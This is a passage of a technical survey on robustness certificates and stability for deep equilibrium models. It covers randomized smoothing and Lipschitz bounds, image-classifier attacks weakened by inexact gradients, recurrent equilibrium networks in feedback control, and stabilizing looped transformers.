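| CIFAR-10, 30 steps from zero | 67% | 45% | 23% | 12.9 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 steps from zero | 50% | 32% | 15% | 2.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 3 steps, reused start | 66% | 45% | 23% | 2.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 1 step, reused start | 63% | 45% | 22% | 1.8 s |
| ImageNet, 14 steps from zero | 45% | 39% | 33% | 88.3 s |
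| ImageNet, 3 steps, reused start | 44% | 39% | 33% | 27.5 s |
| ImageNet, 1 step, reused start | 40% | 34% | 32% | 15.2 s |

On CIFAR-10, reuse raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 32 to 45 percent for the same computing time. The noise reduces accuracy. With s = 0.12, the same CIFAR-10 model had 86 percent accuracy but could not certify any image at radius 0.5.

At a perturbation length of 108/255, the smoothed DEQ with three reused steps certified 52 percent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 38 percent for the converted LBEN. Gao and colleagues caution that the two figures are not fully comparable, because only the smoothed DEQ's guarantee is probabilistic.

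### Certificates when the solver stops early

Lipschitz bounds and monDEQ verifiers apply to the exact equilibrium. Müller and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the certificate then holds for any solver that converges. But in practice a solver returns an approximation, and its label can differ from the equilibrium's.

The certified radius can include an allowance for this error. Suppose the computed scores are always within a distance e of the exact ones. The error can change the difference between two scores by up to √2e at the original input and by the same amount at the changed input. If M is the computed margin, the computed label stays the same for all changes shorter than

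(M − 2√2 e)/(√2 γ) = M/(√2 γ) − 2e/γ.

The residual bound for contractions gives a value for e. With κ = 0.99 and a residual of 0.001, the state may be off by as much as 0.1, so e = 0.1 if ‖W_o‖ = 1. In the example with a margin of 0.8 and γ = 1, the radius then falls from 0.566 to 0.366.

The error limit must also hold at every perturbed input, and an attacker could look for inputs on which the solver converges slowly. The system therefore has to check the residual on each input and reject the result if the residual is too large. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it works for any function, including one defined as 30 solver steps from zero, whether or not those steps reach an equilibrium.

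### Attacks that fail because of poor gradients

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the gradient is wrong, the attack fails and the network looks robust. The implicit gradient of a DEQ is correct only at an equilibrium, so an unconverged solver can cause this.

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) trained a DEQ with 10 million parameters on CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered by up to 8/255 per value. The solver ran for only 8 steps in the forward pass and 7 in the backward pass. The relative residual never fell below 0.75, so the solver was still far from an equilibrium.

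| Attack on the unconverged DEQ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| 10 steps, implicit gradient | 79.97% |
| 1,000 steps, implicit gradient | 80.10% |
| 10 steps, gradient through unrolled solver steps | 37.07% |
| Square attack, which uses no gradients | 5.95% |

The implicit-gradient attack raised accuracy slightly, which strongly suggests its direction was useless. Without the last two attacks, this network would have seemed almost perfectly robust.

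Part of the problem remained even with convergence. Yang and colleagues used 50 solver steps in each direction to test a defense that reads the label from an intermediate solver state. The defense was 75.25 percent accurate under an attack aimed at the final state, but only 12.44 percent accurate when the attack used gradients estimated at intermediate states.

They then compared their best defense, which averages the solver's states, with feedforward networks of similar size. All the networks had been trained on adversarial examples.

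| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | 10-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| DEQ-Large | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| DEQ-XL | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

A network's robust accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy under the most successful attack. By that measure, the DEQs are slightly worse than the feedforward networks, with 47.12 percent compared with 48.51 for the smaller pair and 51.70 compared with 52.19 for the larger one. Yang and colleagues, however, describe the DEQs as competitive or slightly better. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, is normally stronger than the 10-step attack but was weaker on both DEQs, so gradient problems may still have affected the result.

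DEQs are not inherently robust to small input changes. Researchers had expected them to be because a fixed point can attract nearby states, but this attraction only corrects errors in the solver's state, and a change in the input moves the fixed point itself. Yang and colleagues trained a DEQ without attacked images, and a 10-step attack reduced its accuracy from 92.53 percent to zero. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from earlier studies and notes that many of them relied on inexact gradients.

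### Comparison with certified feedforward networks

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for certifying robustness to input changes of limited Euclidean length. With randomized smoothing, DEQs do about as well as feedforward networks. Under the same training and testing conditions, smoothing certified 45 percent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 for a DEQ and 41 percent for a ResNet-110. At most other radii, the two networks were within one or two percentage points of each other.

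Equilibrium models clearly trail feedforward Lipschitz networks in certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the converted LBEN certifies 15.3 percent of images at a radius of 108/255, while the large SLL network certifies 22.2 percent. The LBEN could not scale to Tiny ImageNet, where the feedforward BRONet, with 75 million parameters, certifies 29.0 percent at 36/255. LipNeXt, a feedforward network with billions of parameters, has since extended certificates to ImageNet. Havens and colleagues attribute the gap to the computation needed to solve for an equilibrium, which kept their models small, and to the large convolution kernels.

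### What a certificate leaves unprotected

A certificate proves that a classifier's label stays the same throughout a region around the input, but that label may be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that confidently misclassifies an image stays wrong throughout the certified region. Certified accuracy does not count such images as successes because the test set includes the correct labels, but a deployed system has no correct labels to check against.

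The certified changes are also small compared with many ordinary ones. Suppose a 32-by-32 grayscale image is black on the left and white on the right. Moving the boundary by one pixel changes 32 values by 1, so the change has length 5.7, about 40 times 36/255. A certificate of radius 36/255 therefore doesn't cover a slight shift of the camera, a rotation, different lighting or a sticker on a road sign.

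Certified accuracy is measured on a sample of test images, but if a network has few inputs, a verifier can cover entire regions of the input space. Müller and colleagues trained a 100-neuron monDEQ to reproduce a table of advice for avoiding aircraft collisions, based on the other aircraft's relative position and heading. They split the input space into small boxes and certified the advice for 82.8 percent of the relevant region. The rest lay mostly along the boundaries between recommendations, but also included a small pocket surrounded by inputs for which the network's output is certified to be a strong right turn.

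## Equilibrium layers in dynamical models and control loops

A classifier treats each image separately, but a model of a machine, or a controller for one, has to carry information from one moment to the next. Revay and colleagues therefore give the equilibrium network a memory. At each time t, their recurrent equilibrium network (REN) solves the usual fixed-point equation with an extra term for a stored state s(t), and then updates that state:

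z(t) = σ(Wz(t) + Cs(t) + Ux(t) + b),

s(t+1) = As(t) + Bz(t) + B_x x(t) + b_s,

y(t) = C_y s(t) + W_o z(t) + Dx(t) + b_y.

A unique z(t) at every step is no longer enough. Take a model with one ReLU neuron and one stored number:

z = max(0, wz + s + x), s(t+1) = 0.5s + 0.4z.

With w = 0, the slope of the next state with respect to the current one is 0.5 or 0.9, so the effect of the initial state fades over time. With w = 0.5, the equilibrium is still unique, z = 2 max(0, s + x), but the slope is 1.3 when the neuron is active. The gap between two trajectories with positive states and the same positive inputs then grows by 30 percent per step.

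A useful model must therefore also be contracting over time, so that its starting state eventually has no effect. A bounded activation does not ensure this. Manchester and colleagues note that a recurrent network with sigmoid activations has bounded states but can still behave chaotically. The third requirement is a bounded gain, which is a Lipschitz bound for whole sequences. The size of a sequence here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries over time.

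### One inequality for uniqueness, contraction and gain

Write Δ for the difference between two trajectories, and let Δv = WΔz + CΔs + UΔx be the difference in what enters the activations. Revay and colleagues look for a positive definite P and a positive diagonal Λ such that

Δs(t+1)ᵀPΔs(t+1) − ΔsᵀPΔs + 2ΔzᵀΛ(Δv − Δz) < γ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖²/γ

for all Δs, Δz and Δx that are not all zero. Both sides are quadratic in these differences, so for given weights and γ this is an LMI in P and Λ. It gives all three guarantees:

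- **Uniqueness.** Setting Δs and Δx to zero leaves 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0, the weighted condition for a unique equilibrium.
- **Contraction.** On actual trajectories the term with Λ is non-negative, by the activation inequality. If the inputs are equal, ΔsᵀPΔs must therefore shrink by at least a fixed factor at every step.
- **Gain.** Adding the inequality over time gives Σ‖Δy‖² ≤ γ² Σ‖Δx‖² + γ Δs(0)ᵀPΔs(0).

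Without a stored state and with D = 0, the inequality reduces to the Lipschitz condition for an LBEN. In the one-neuron model, some γ satisfies the inequality exactly when w < 0.2, which is also when the slope 0.5 + 0.4/(1 − w) is below 1. With w = 0 and y = s, the inequality certifies every γ above 4. The exact gain is 4, because a lasting increase of 1 in a positive input eventually raises s by 4.

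Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, object that REN bounds leave out errors in the starting state, which matter when a controller restarts its model often. γ alone does leave them out, but the last term of the sum bounds their effect if P is also kept. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's method takes a trained network, unrolls it over a fixed number of steps, treats the starting state as part of the input and solves a program similar to LipSDP. For a simulated system of tanks, the bounds were about 1 percent above the largest sensitivity they found on short sequences and about 30 percent above it on long ones.

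### Weights that keep the memory stable

Training must choose the weights, P and Λ together, and the inequality is not jointly convex in them. Like the well-posed matrices, the stable matrices of a linear model do not form a convex set. In an example from Manchester and colleagues, the matrices (0.5, 2; 0, 0) and (0, 0; 2, 0.5) both have spectral radius 0.5, but their average has spectral radius 1.25.

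Revay and colleagues multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix E and the activation equation by Λ. With F = EA, B̃ = EB, C̃ = ΛC and W̃ = ΛW, the model is well-posed and contracting if

```
    | E + Eᵀ − R    −C̃ᵀ              Fᵀ |
H = | −C̃            2Λ − W̃ − W̃ᵀ     B̃ᵀ |  ≻ 0,
    | F              B̃               R  |
```

and the matching norm is P = EᵀR⁻¹E. As in the LBEN formula, H = XᵀX + εI with an arbitrary square matrix X guarantees this. The blocks of H directly give R, F, B̃ and C̃. The other matrices are

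E = ½(H_11 + R + Y − Yᵀ) and W̃ = Λ − ½(H_22 + N − Nᵀ),

where Y and N are arbitrary and Λ has exponentials on its diagonal. E is always invertible, so dividing out E and Λ recovers A, B, C and W. The remaining weights are free, and every model of this kind has some finite gain. A similar formula with extra terms enforces a chosen γ.

The resulting class contains all stable linear systems and all standard feedforward networks. Revay and colleagues tested it on vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet, recorded on the ground while a device shook one wing. The models had about 118,000 parameters and predicted the readings of three accelerometers. The table gives the prediction error, as a share of the measured signal, and the largest gain that a search found. In the acyclic version, W is strictly triangular, so the model needs no iterative solver.

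| Prescribed gain bound | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic REN, largest gain found | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| Acyclic REN, error | 30.0% | 25.7% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.2% | 16.2% |
| Full REN, largest gain found | 9.1 | 17.1 | 36.0 | 44.6 | 57.9 | 85.3 |
| Full REN, error | 30.3% | 26.8% | 21.8% | 19.9% | 19.3% | 16.8% |

A tight bound reduces accuracy here, which is unavoidable if the structure itself resonates strongly. Without a prescribed bound, the REN predicted slightly better than an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, and was about a tenth as sensitive as a plain recurrent network. Connections among the neurons within a time step also helped, as an earlier contracting model without them (W = 0) had an error of 24 percent. But feedback among the neurons did not help, since the acyclic version had a lower error at every bound.

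### Removing the equilibrium layer

The equilibrium layer may not be worth its computation if loops within a time step bring no benefit. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) sets W = 0 and replaces the activation with a deep feedforward network, built from sandwich layers, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The linear part, from the network's output back to its input, must have a gain below 1, so that the product of the two gains is below 1, which guarantees contraction.

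This test looks stricter than the REN inequality because it ignores the sign of the feedback. For example, the model s(t+1) = 0.5s − z with z = max(0, s + x) contracts, even though its linear part has a gain of 2. Since max(0, v) = v/2 + |v|/2, the linear part can absorb v/2, which reduces its gain to 0.5 and leaves the function |v|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Barbara and colleagues note more generally that training adjusts both parts together, so it can learn such rescalings by itself.

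On a graphics processor, R2DNs computed their outputs 14.5 to 45.7 times faster than acyclic RENs with similar numbers of parameters. In the control task, the time per step fell from 767 to 16.8 microseconds. Acyclic RENs are slow on such processors because they have to compute their neurons one after another. The R2DN was slightly less accurate on the F-16 data and on CIFAR-10 images read pixel by pixel, but better at estimating the state of a simulated chemical reaction. These tests covered contracting models without a prescribed gain. The current formula for a prescribed gain sets D = 0, which may limit accuracy under tight bounds.

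### What a gain bound does in a feedback loop

Suppose a machine, which control engineers call the plant, has a single state p and follows

p(t+1) = 0.5p(t) + u(t) + d(t),

where d is a disturbance and a network computes the control signal u from p. The plant's gain from u + d to p is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If the network has Lipschitz bound γ, then, for trajectories from the same starting state,

‖Δp‖ ≤ 2(‖Δu‖ + ‖Δd‖) ≤ 2γ‖Δp‖ + 2‖Δd‖.

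If 2γ < 1, then ‖Δp‖ ≤ 2‖Δd‖/(1 − 2γ). This is the small-gain argument that a loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is below 1. With γ = 0.4, the loop amplifies disturbances at most tenfold, and the controller u = 0.4p reaches this limit. With γ = 0.5, the controller u = 0.5p gives p(t+1) = p(t) + d(t), and a constant disturbance makes the state grow without bound. Fixing γ = 0.4 before training therefore guarantees that the loop will be stable whatever the network learns.

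The weakness of the argument is that it cannot tell a controller that pushes the plant back from one that pushes it further away. The controller u = −max(0, p) has Lipschitz constant 1, so the product is 2 and the test fails. Yet the loop is very stable. With z = max(0, p) and equal disturbances,

Δp(t+1)² = (0.5Δp − Δz)² = 0.25Δp² − Δz(Δp − Δz) ≤ 0.25Δp²,

because the activation inequality makes Δz(Δp − Δz) non-negative. Differences halve at every step. The proof puts the plant and the network into one inequality instead of summarizing each by a number. It also works for the unstable plant p(t+1) = 1.2p + u with u = −0.7p − max(0, p), which gives the same loop. A small-gain test could not even start there, since the plant alone has no finite gain.

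### Certificates for trained controllers

Calafiore and El Ghaoui extend this reasoning to any linear plant with an equilibrium network as its controller. The network recomputes its equilibrium from each measurement and has no memory of its own. If v is what enters the activations, they look for P and Λ such that

p(t+1)ᵀPp(t+1) − ρ²pᵀPp + 2zᵀΛ(v − z) ≤ 0

for all p and z, with ρ < 1. The plant's state then decays to zero from every starting point. This version assumes zero biases, and a version for differences covers the rest.

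They also require λ(|W|) < 1 for well-posedness, but this second test is stricter than necessary for slopes between 0 and 1. If the inequality holds strictly, setting p = 0 already yields the weighted condition, as in a REN.

The inequality is an LMI when the controller is fixed, but the problem is not convex when the controller is also a variable. Calafiore and El Ghaoui therefore train the controller first, projecting the weights to keep the network well-posed, and accept it only if it satisfies the LMI or passes a separate check for a limited region. If it fails, they train again. Unlike a direct parameterization, this procedure can end without a certified controller.

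They also prove that, for one unstable plant with a single state and a hard limit on the control signal, an equilibrium network achieves a strictly lower long-run cost than every permitted linear controller, even one with memory. A linear controller's response scales with the state, so keeping it within the limit at large states also weakens it at small ones. The theorem does not show that equilibrium networks outperform other nonlinear controllers, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui explain why no such result can hold.

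The combined LMI is difficult to use for deep networks because its size grows with the total number of neurons. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) split it up and use fast Lipschitz estimation to avoid the full matrix. The size of the remaining network-related part depends only on the widths of the last two layers, however deep the network is. The small-gain test is a special case of their condition, so the method can keep some information about how plant and network interact without the computation needed to keep all of it. Their plant is linear, but the loop may also contain an uncertain component, such as a delay or a saturating actuator, that satisfies known quadratic constraints. They assume rather than prove that the whole loop has a unique trajectory.

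### Controllers that stabilize by construction

There is a way to avoid both the gain limit and the check after training, if the designer has a model of the plant. Suppose the plant is linear,

p(t+1) = A_p p(t) + B_p u(t) + d(t),

and a sensor measures C_p p. The controller runs a copy of the model, called an observer, and corrects it with the prediction error e:

p̂(t+1) = A_p p̂ + B_p u + Le, e = C_p p − C_p p̂, u = −Kp̂ + Q(e).

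Here Q is any contracting system with finite gain, for instance a REN. Subtracting the two state equations gives

p(t+1) − p̂(t+1) = (A_p − LC_p)(p − p̂) + d(t).

The control signal cancels out of e because it moves the plant and its copy equally. Q therefore cannot influence its own input, so there is no loop through Q that could become unstable, and training can make Q's gain arbitrarily large. This is the Youla parameterization from classical linear control. If Q ranges over all stable linear systems, the parameterization also covers every stabilizing linear controller.

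The assumptions are that the model is exact and that the plant is stabilizable and detectable. Stabilizable means that some matrix K gives A_p − B_pK a spectral radius below 1, and detectable means that some matrix L does the same for A_p − LC_p.

Revay and colleagues tried this on a simulated two-state plant with its control signal limited to between −5 and 5. They used a random contracting REN with 500 neurons as Q and trained only its output weights, which made the training problem convex. The controller responded strongly to small disturbances, driving the output to zero, but limited its response to large ones to keep the control signal within bounds. The best linear Q of the same kind had to respond conservatively to both. Stability was guaranteed for every disturbance, but training enforced the control limit only for the sampled ones.

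### Nonlinear plants

The cancellation fails if the plant is nonlinear, because the effect of a disturbance on the estimation error can depend on the plant's state, which Q influences. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case, assuming that the designer already has a stabilizing base controller and an observer. If the plant is linear, or if the sensors measure its full state, a contracting Q with finite gain still gives a contracting closed loop with finite gain. For a nonlinear plant with partial measurements, the closed loop can lose this property under unknown disturbances, but it still contracts in its response to known inputs, such as a reference signal, and its response to unknown disturbances stays bounded.

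The observer can be a trained network. Revay and colleagues show that its estimates converge to the true state if the observer is contracting, meaning that all its solutions approach each other, and the plant's true trajectory is one of those solutions. They trained a REN to reconstruct 51 values along a simulated reaction from one sensor in the middle. A copy of the simulation started from the wrong state never converged to the true trajectory, but the observer quickly did. The REN formula guarantees contraction, but training only approximately makes the true trajectory a solution. The remaining error is proportional to the largest one-step mismatch between the observer and the plant over all states, and the training data show this mismatch only at the sampled states.

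Gokhale and colleagues prove when a designer may build the controller and the observer separately for a nonlinear plant in continuous time. They assume that

- the plant contracts at some rate c_K when the controller sees the true state;
- the observer contracts at some rate c_O for every control signal and measurement;
- the observer reproduces the plant's equations exactly when its estimate is correct;
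- the controller has a Lipschitz constant ℓ_K, and the plant responds to its control signal with a Lipschitz constant ℓ_u.

The estimation error then decays at rate c_O, and the plant converges to its equilibrium from any starting state, even if the complete loop is not contracting. The theorem also bounds the disturbance that a wrong initial estimate causes. With c_K = 1, c_O = 2 and ℓ_uℓ_K = 3, a plant that starts at rest with an estimate off by 1 stays within 3(e⁻ᵗ − e⁻²ᵗ) of its equilibrium, a bound that never exceeds 0.75.

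The examples are still small. In the earlier version of this work, Gokhale and colleagues fitted a network with eight tanh neurons to a simulated pair of water tanks. They then used linear matrix inequalities (LMIs) to design a controller that brought the output to a chosen level.

### The modelled plant and the real one

All the closed-loop tests described here were simulations, and each certificate applies to the equations the designer wrote down. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, stress that a model learned from data is only approximate, so the analysis must represent its error as either a bounded disturbance or a probability distribution.

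A small error can undo the strongest of these guarantees. Suppose the real plant follows p(t+1) = 0.6p + u + d, but the observer uses 0.5 in place of 0.6, and K = L = 0. The prediction error now satisfies

e(t+1) = 0.5e + 0.1p + d,

so Q influences its own input again, through p. The gain from Q's output back to e is 0.1/(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.5. By the small-gain argument, the loop remains stable if Q has a gain below 2. With Q(e) = 2e, a constant disturbance makes the state grow without limit, although the certificate for the modelled plant allows this Q and any larger gain. A prescribed Lipschitz bound on Q is therefore useful even where the theory for the exact model does not ask for one.

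Gokhale and colleagues also extend their theorem to plants that differ from the model and bound the resulting error. The uncertain component in Wang and colleagues' analysis can represent dynamics that the model leaves out. Both analyses need a limit on the mismatch between plant and model, which has to come from knowledge of the plant.

If the computer stops the equilibrium solver early to keep up with the machine, it adds an error of its own. Contraction limits the total effect of these errors, as it does for inexact solver steps. In the one-neuron model with w = 0, an error of at most ε in z at every step shifts the stored state by at most 4ε.

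## Large equilibrium and looped models: partial guarantees and local stability

The conditions on W in the earlier sections assume a layer of the form σ(Wz + Ux + b), where the activation acts on each entry separately and has slopes between 0 and 1. In a large language or image model, the repeated layer is a block of operations, and some of them do not fit this form. Attention does not fit because it multiplies quantities that each depend on the state. A block of several ordinary layers still fits, because one can stack their states into one longer vector, as in the feedforward example of the first section.

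Normalization causes a different problem. It subtracts the mean of a group of values and divides by their standard deviation s, so it can enlarge small differences by a factor of up to 1/s. Implementations add a constant ε, often 10⁻⁵, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which caps the factor at 1/√ε, or about 316. A proof that covers every state must use this cap, even if s stays close to 1 in practice. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) reports that shrinking the input to a small transformer block raised the norm of the block's derivative from 0.24 to 981.

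Yet large models need normalization to train. In *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) moved layer normalization from the end of a transformer DEQ's block to the start, and training on WikiText-103 diverged after about 25,000 steps. They considered the provably convergent layers of Winston and Kolter and of Revay and colleagues too inflexible for large models, and looked for a weaker substitute.

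### A penalty on the derivative

Let f(z) be the repeated block for a fixed input, and let D be its derivative with respect to the state z, evaluated at the equilibrium z*. For the simple layer, D = JW. The spectral radius ρ(D) is the largest absolute value of D's eigenvalues. If ρ(D) < 1, forward iteration converges from any state close enough to z*, and the matching iteration for the gradient also converges.

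D is too large to compute. In the WikiText-103 model, the state has about 110,000 entries per example, so D has about 12 billion. Bai and colleagues therefore use the inequalities

ρ(D) ≤ ‖D‖ ≤ ‖D‖_F,

where ‖D‖ is the spectral norm and the Frobenius norm ‖D‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The Frobenius norm is easy to estimate. Draw a vector r of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The average of rrᵀ is the identity, so the average of ‖rᵀD‖² is the trace of DDᵀ, which equals ‖D‖_F². Backpropagation computes rᵀD without forming D. Training adds c‖rᵀD‖²/n to the loss, where n is the number of state entries and c sets the strength. One random vector per example is enough, because the errors average out over a batch.

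The penalty encourages stability but does not guarantee it. If D has a single diagonal entry of 2 and zeros elsewhere, ρ(D) is 2 but the penalty is only 4c/n. Conversely, D = 0.1I is a strong contraction, but its Frobenius norm is 33 for n = 110,000, so we could not use the inequality to prove it stable. The penalty also applies only at the equilibria of training examples. Measurements on validation data did show that the penalty limited ρ(D) during training.

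The table gives the 2021 results, with the number of block evaluations in parentheses. The last column gives the results for an unpenalized model when the researchers stopped its solver early.

| Task | No penalty | With penalty | No penalty, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 24.0 (30) | 24.9 (12) | 29.2 (12) |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 93.6% (17) | 93.1% (6) | 89.1% (6) |
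| ImageNet, small model | 75.4% (27) | 74.5% (14) | not given |
| ImageNet, large model | 77.5% (30) | 76.8% (15) | not given |

The penalty cut the language model's training time from 3.1 times that of an 18-layer Transformer-XL to 1.5 times. It also allowed the block with normalization at the start, which had previously diverged, to reach a perplexity of 24.5. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces but does not eliminate the growing instability, and that too strong a penalty lowers accuracy.

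### Bounding every component

In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, Sato and Iiduka instead rebuild an image model so that its block is provably a contraction. Their starting point is the multiscale DEQ, which holds the hidden image at four resolutions and exchanges information among them. They bound the Lipschitz constant of each operation and combine the bounds into a contraction factor κ for the whole block:

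- Normalization only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a learned number of size at most 1. It no longer divides by the standard deviation.
- ReLU becomes max(0, tv), with a slope t of at most 1.
- After every training step, a projection returns each convolution to a norm of at most 2.
- A residual connection z + g(z), whose bound is 1 plus that of g, becomes the weighted average (1 − α)z + αg(z).
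- Doubling an image's height and width repeats each value four times, which doubles the image's Euclidean length. The largest change of resolution therefore has a factor of 8, and the model gives such connections exponentially smaller weights.

If κ < 1, the Banach theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium. The norm of D is then also below 1, so the gradient solver converges too. The experiments on CIFAR-10 varied κ by changing the slope t.

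| Model | κ | Accuracy | Training speed | Evaluations, forward and backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiscale DEQ | no bound | 93.23% | 1× | 17.9 and 20 |
| With Jacobian penalty | no bound | 91.86% | 2.22× | 7 and 8 |
| Lipschitz version | 14.43 | 93.73% | 1.28× | 16.0 and 19.9 |
| Lipschitz version | 1.0 | 91.44% | 3.33× | 5.4 and 2.9 |
| Lipschitz version | 0.03 | 90.47% | 4.75× | 2.0 and 2.0 |

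Only the model in the last row has a guarantee, since κ = 1 is not enough for the theorem. This model trains 4.75 times faster than the original but is 2.8 percentage points less accurate. With κ = 0.03, two applications of the block reduce any initial error to less than 0.1 percent of its size, so the model is close to an ordinary network of two blocks.

The bound is also a poor guide to which changes matter. Sato and Iiduka started from the version with κ = 1 and undid one change at a time. Restoring the original normalization raised accuracy to 92.78 percent but removed the entire speedup, because the solver reached its limit in both the forward and backward passes. Removing the limit on the convolutions raised accuracy to 91.94 percent and made training slightly faster, although no bound below 1 then holds. Finally, κ bounds the effect of the state on the next state, not the sensitivity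 of the output to the image.

### Exact gradients for an inexact equilibrium

When the solver stops early, the implicit gradient is wrong, and this error can destabilize training even if an equilibrium exists. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* removes the error with a solver that can run backwards. It keeps two copies of the state, z and z′, and updates them in turn:

z′(k+1) = (1 − β) z′(k) + β f(z(k)),

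z(k+1) = (1 − β) z(k) + β f(z′(k+1)).

Given the final pair, the second equation gives z(k) = (z(k+1) − βf(z′(k+1)))/(1 − β), and the first then gives z′(k). Backpropagation can therefore recompute every intermediate state instead of storing it, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. Apart from rounding, the gradient is exact for the computation the model carried out. Dividing by 1 − β magnifies rounding errors, fivefold per update when β = 0.8.

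On WikiText-103, a reversible DEQ with 94 million parameters reached a perplexity of 24.6 with 4 evaluations of the block, 23.4 with 8 and 23.2 with 12. On CIFAR-10, a version with 5 million parameters matched the accuracy of a ResNet-101 with 40 million.

The convergence theorem still assumes that f is a contraction. If f has contraction factor κ and β is below 2/(1 + κ), each step shrinks the error to at most |1 − β| + βκ times its previous value. The trained block is not constrained to be a contraction, so the theorem does not cover it. Training can still work well, because the gradient is that of the finite sequence of steps, whether or not the sequence has converged.

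### Looped transformers and linear stability

Looped transformers are designed around this view. They apply one block of layers repeatedly and are trained by backpropagating through the loops. Other layers usually encode the text before the loop and turn the final state into predictions after it. Running more loops adds computation without adding parameters, but this helps only if the state does not explode or drift away from useful values.

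If the loop has a fixed point z*, a state that differs from it by a small error e differs by about De after one more loop, and by about Dᵏe after k loops. Consider

```
D = | 0.5  10  |
    |  0   0.5 |
```

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so ρ(D) = 0.5, but the spectral norm is about 10.02. An error of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), (7.5, 0.125) and (5, 0.0625). It stays longer than its initial length for seven loops, then decays toward zero. The norm measures the worst growth in a single step, and here that growth can't repeat because the second entry affects the first but not the reverse.

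D is a contraction in another norm. If one measures errors by the larger of |e_1|/100 and |e_2|, every step shrinks them by at least the factor 0.6. A suitable norm exists for every matrix with a spectral radius below 1. Close to z*, a smooth f differs from its linear approximation by an amount that is small compared with the error, so f contracts in the same norm. This proves local convergence, but "close" may mean very close. The map

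f(z) = (0.5z_1 + 10z_2, 0.5z_2 + 0.1z_1²)

has a fixed point at zero with exactly this D. Iteration from (0, 0.02) converges to zero, whereas iteration from (0, 0.03) grows without limit. The temporary growth carries the state out of the region where the linear approximation holds. There is also a second fixed point, at (0.25, 0.0125).

A small spectral radius does not limit sensitivity either. Adding a small vector δ to the output of f moves the fixed point by about (I − D)⁻¹δ. In this example (I − D)⁻¹ = (2, 40; 0, 2), so the fixed point can move by about 40 times the length of δ.

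Language models have a similar triangular structure because each token (a word or part of a word) receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. D is therefore block-triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of its diagonal blocks. Buehlmaier points out that, at a given fixed point, the influence of one token on another can thus increase the norm and the temporary growth, but not the spectral radius.

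### Constraining the linear part of the loop

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, separate the linear part of a looped transformer from the rest:

z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bx + R(z(k), x),

where x is the encoded text and R contains attention and the other nonlinear operations. Without R, the loop converges from every starting state exactly when ρ(A) < 1. Earlier designs do not ensure this. Adding the input to the state gives A = I, with a spectral radius of exactly 1, and combining the two through a learned matrix leaves A unconstrained.

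In training runs at different learning rates, the unconstrained models that diverged had learned a ρ(A) of at least 1, while those that converged had kept ρ(A) below 1. Parcae enforces this linear condition, ρ(A) < 1, through direct parameterization. It makes A diagonal and computes each entry as exp(−δ exp(a)), with a trainable a and a positive step size δ, so the entry always lies between 0 and 1. The unconstrained model trained successfully only at the lowest of five learning rates. With extra normalization of the state, it trained at two, and Parcae trained at all five. In another test, a model with 140 million parameters diverged until the researchers constrained A, which suggests that a large ρ(A) is a cause of the divergence. But loss spikes still appeared late in large runs, after about 170,000 steps, until they also normalized the encoded input.

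Stability also improved quality. Validation perplexity was up to 6.3 percent lower than for earlier looped models, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 2.99 points higher on a set of benchmarks than an ordinary transformer of the same size.

The stability of the full loop depends on D, the sum of A and the derivative of R, so the condition on A does not determine it. In one dimension, if A = 0.5 and R has slope 0.8, then D = 1.3 and the fixed point is unstable. If A = 1.2 and R has slope −0.5, then D = 0.7 and the fixed point attracts nearby states.

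For the full loop, Buehlmaier proves a weaker result. Normalization inside R keeps its output below some constant C, whatever the state. If the entries of the diagonal matrix A lie between 0 and a < 1, then

‖z(k)‖ ≤ aᵏ‖z(0)‖ + C/(1 − a).

The state therefore stays bounded, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. This does not establish that the fixed point is unique or that the loop reaches it.

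Experiments with a simplified version of Parcae show the difference. Buehlmaier ran ten networks with random weights and 32 channels, using the same a for every channel. With a = 0.3, nine settled, and D had an average norm of 1.88 and an average spectral radius of 0.84. In this setting, every fixed point that the loop reached had a norm above 1 and a spectral radius below 1. The result for the spectral radius is nearly guaranteed, since forward iteration hardly ever settles at a fixed point with a spectral radius above 1. The failures are more informative, with one or two of the ten networks, depending on a, still not settled after 20,000 loops. At 256 channels with a = 0.9, 29 percent had not settled.

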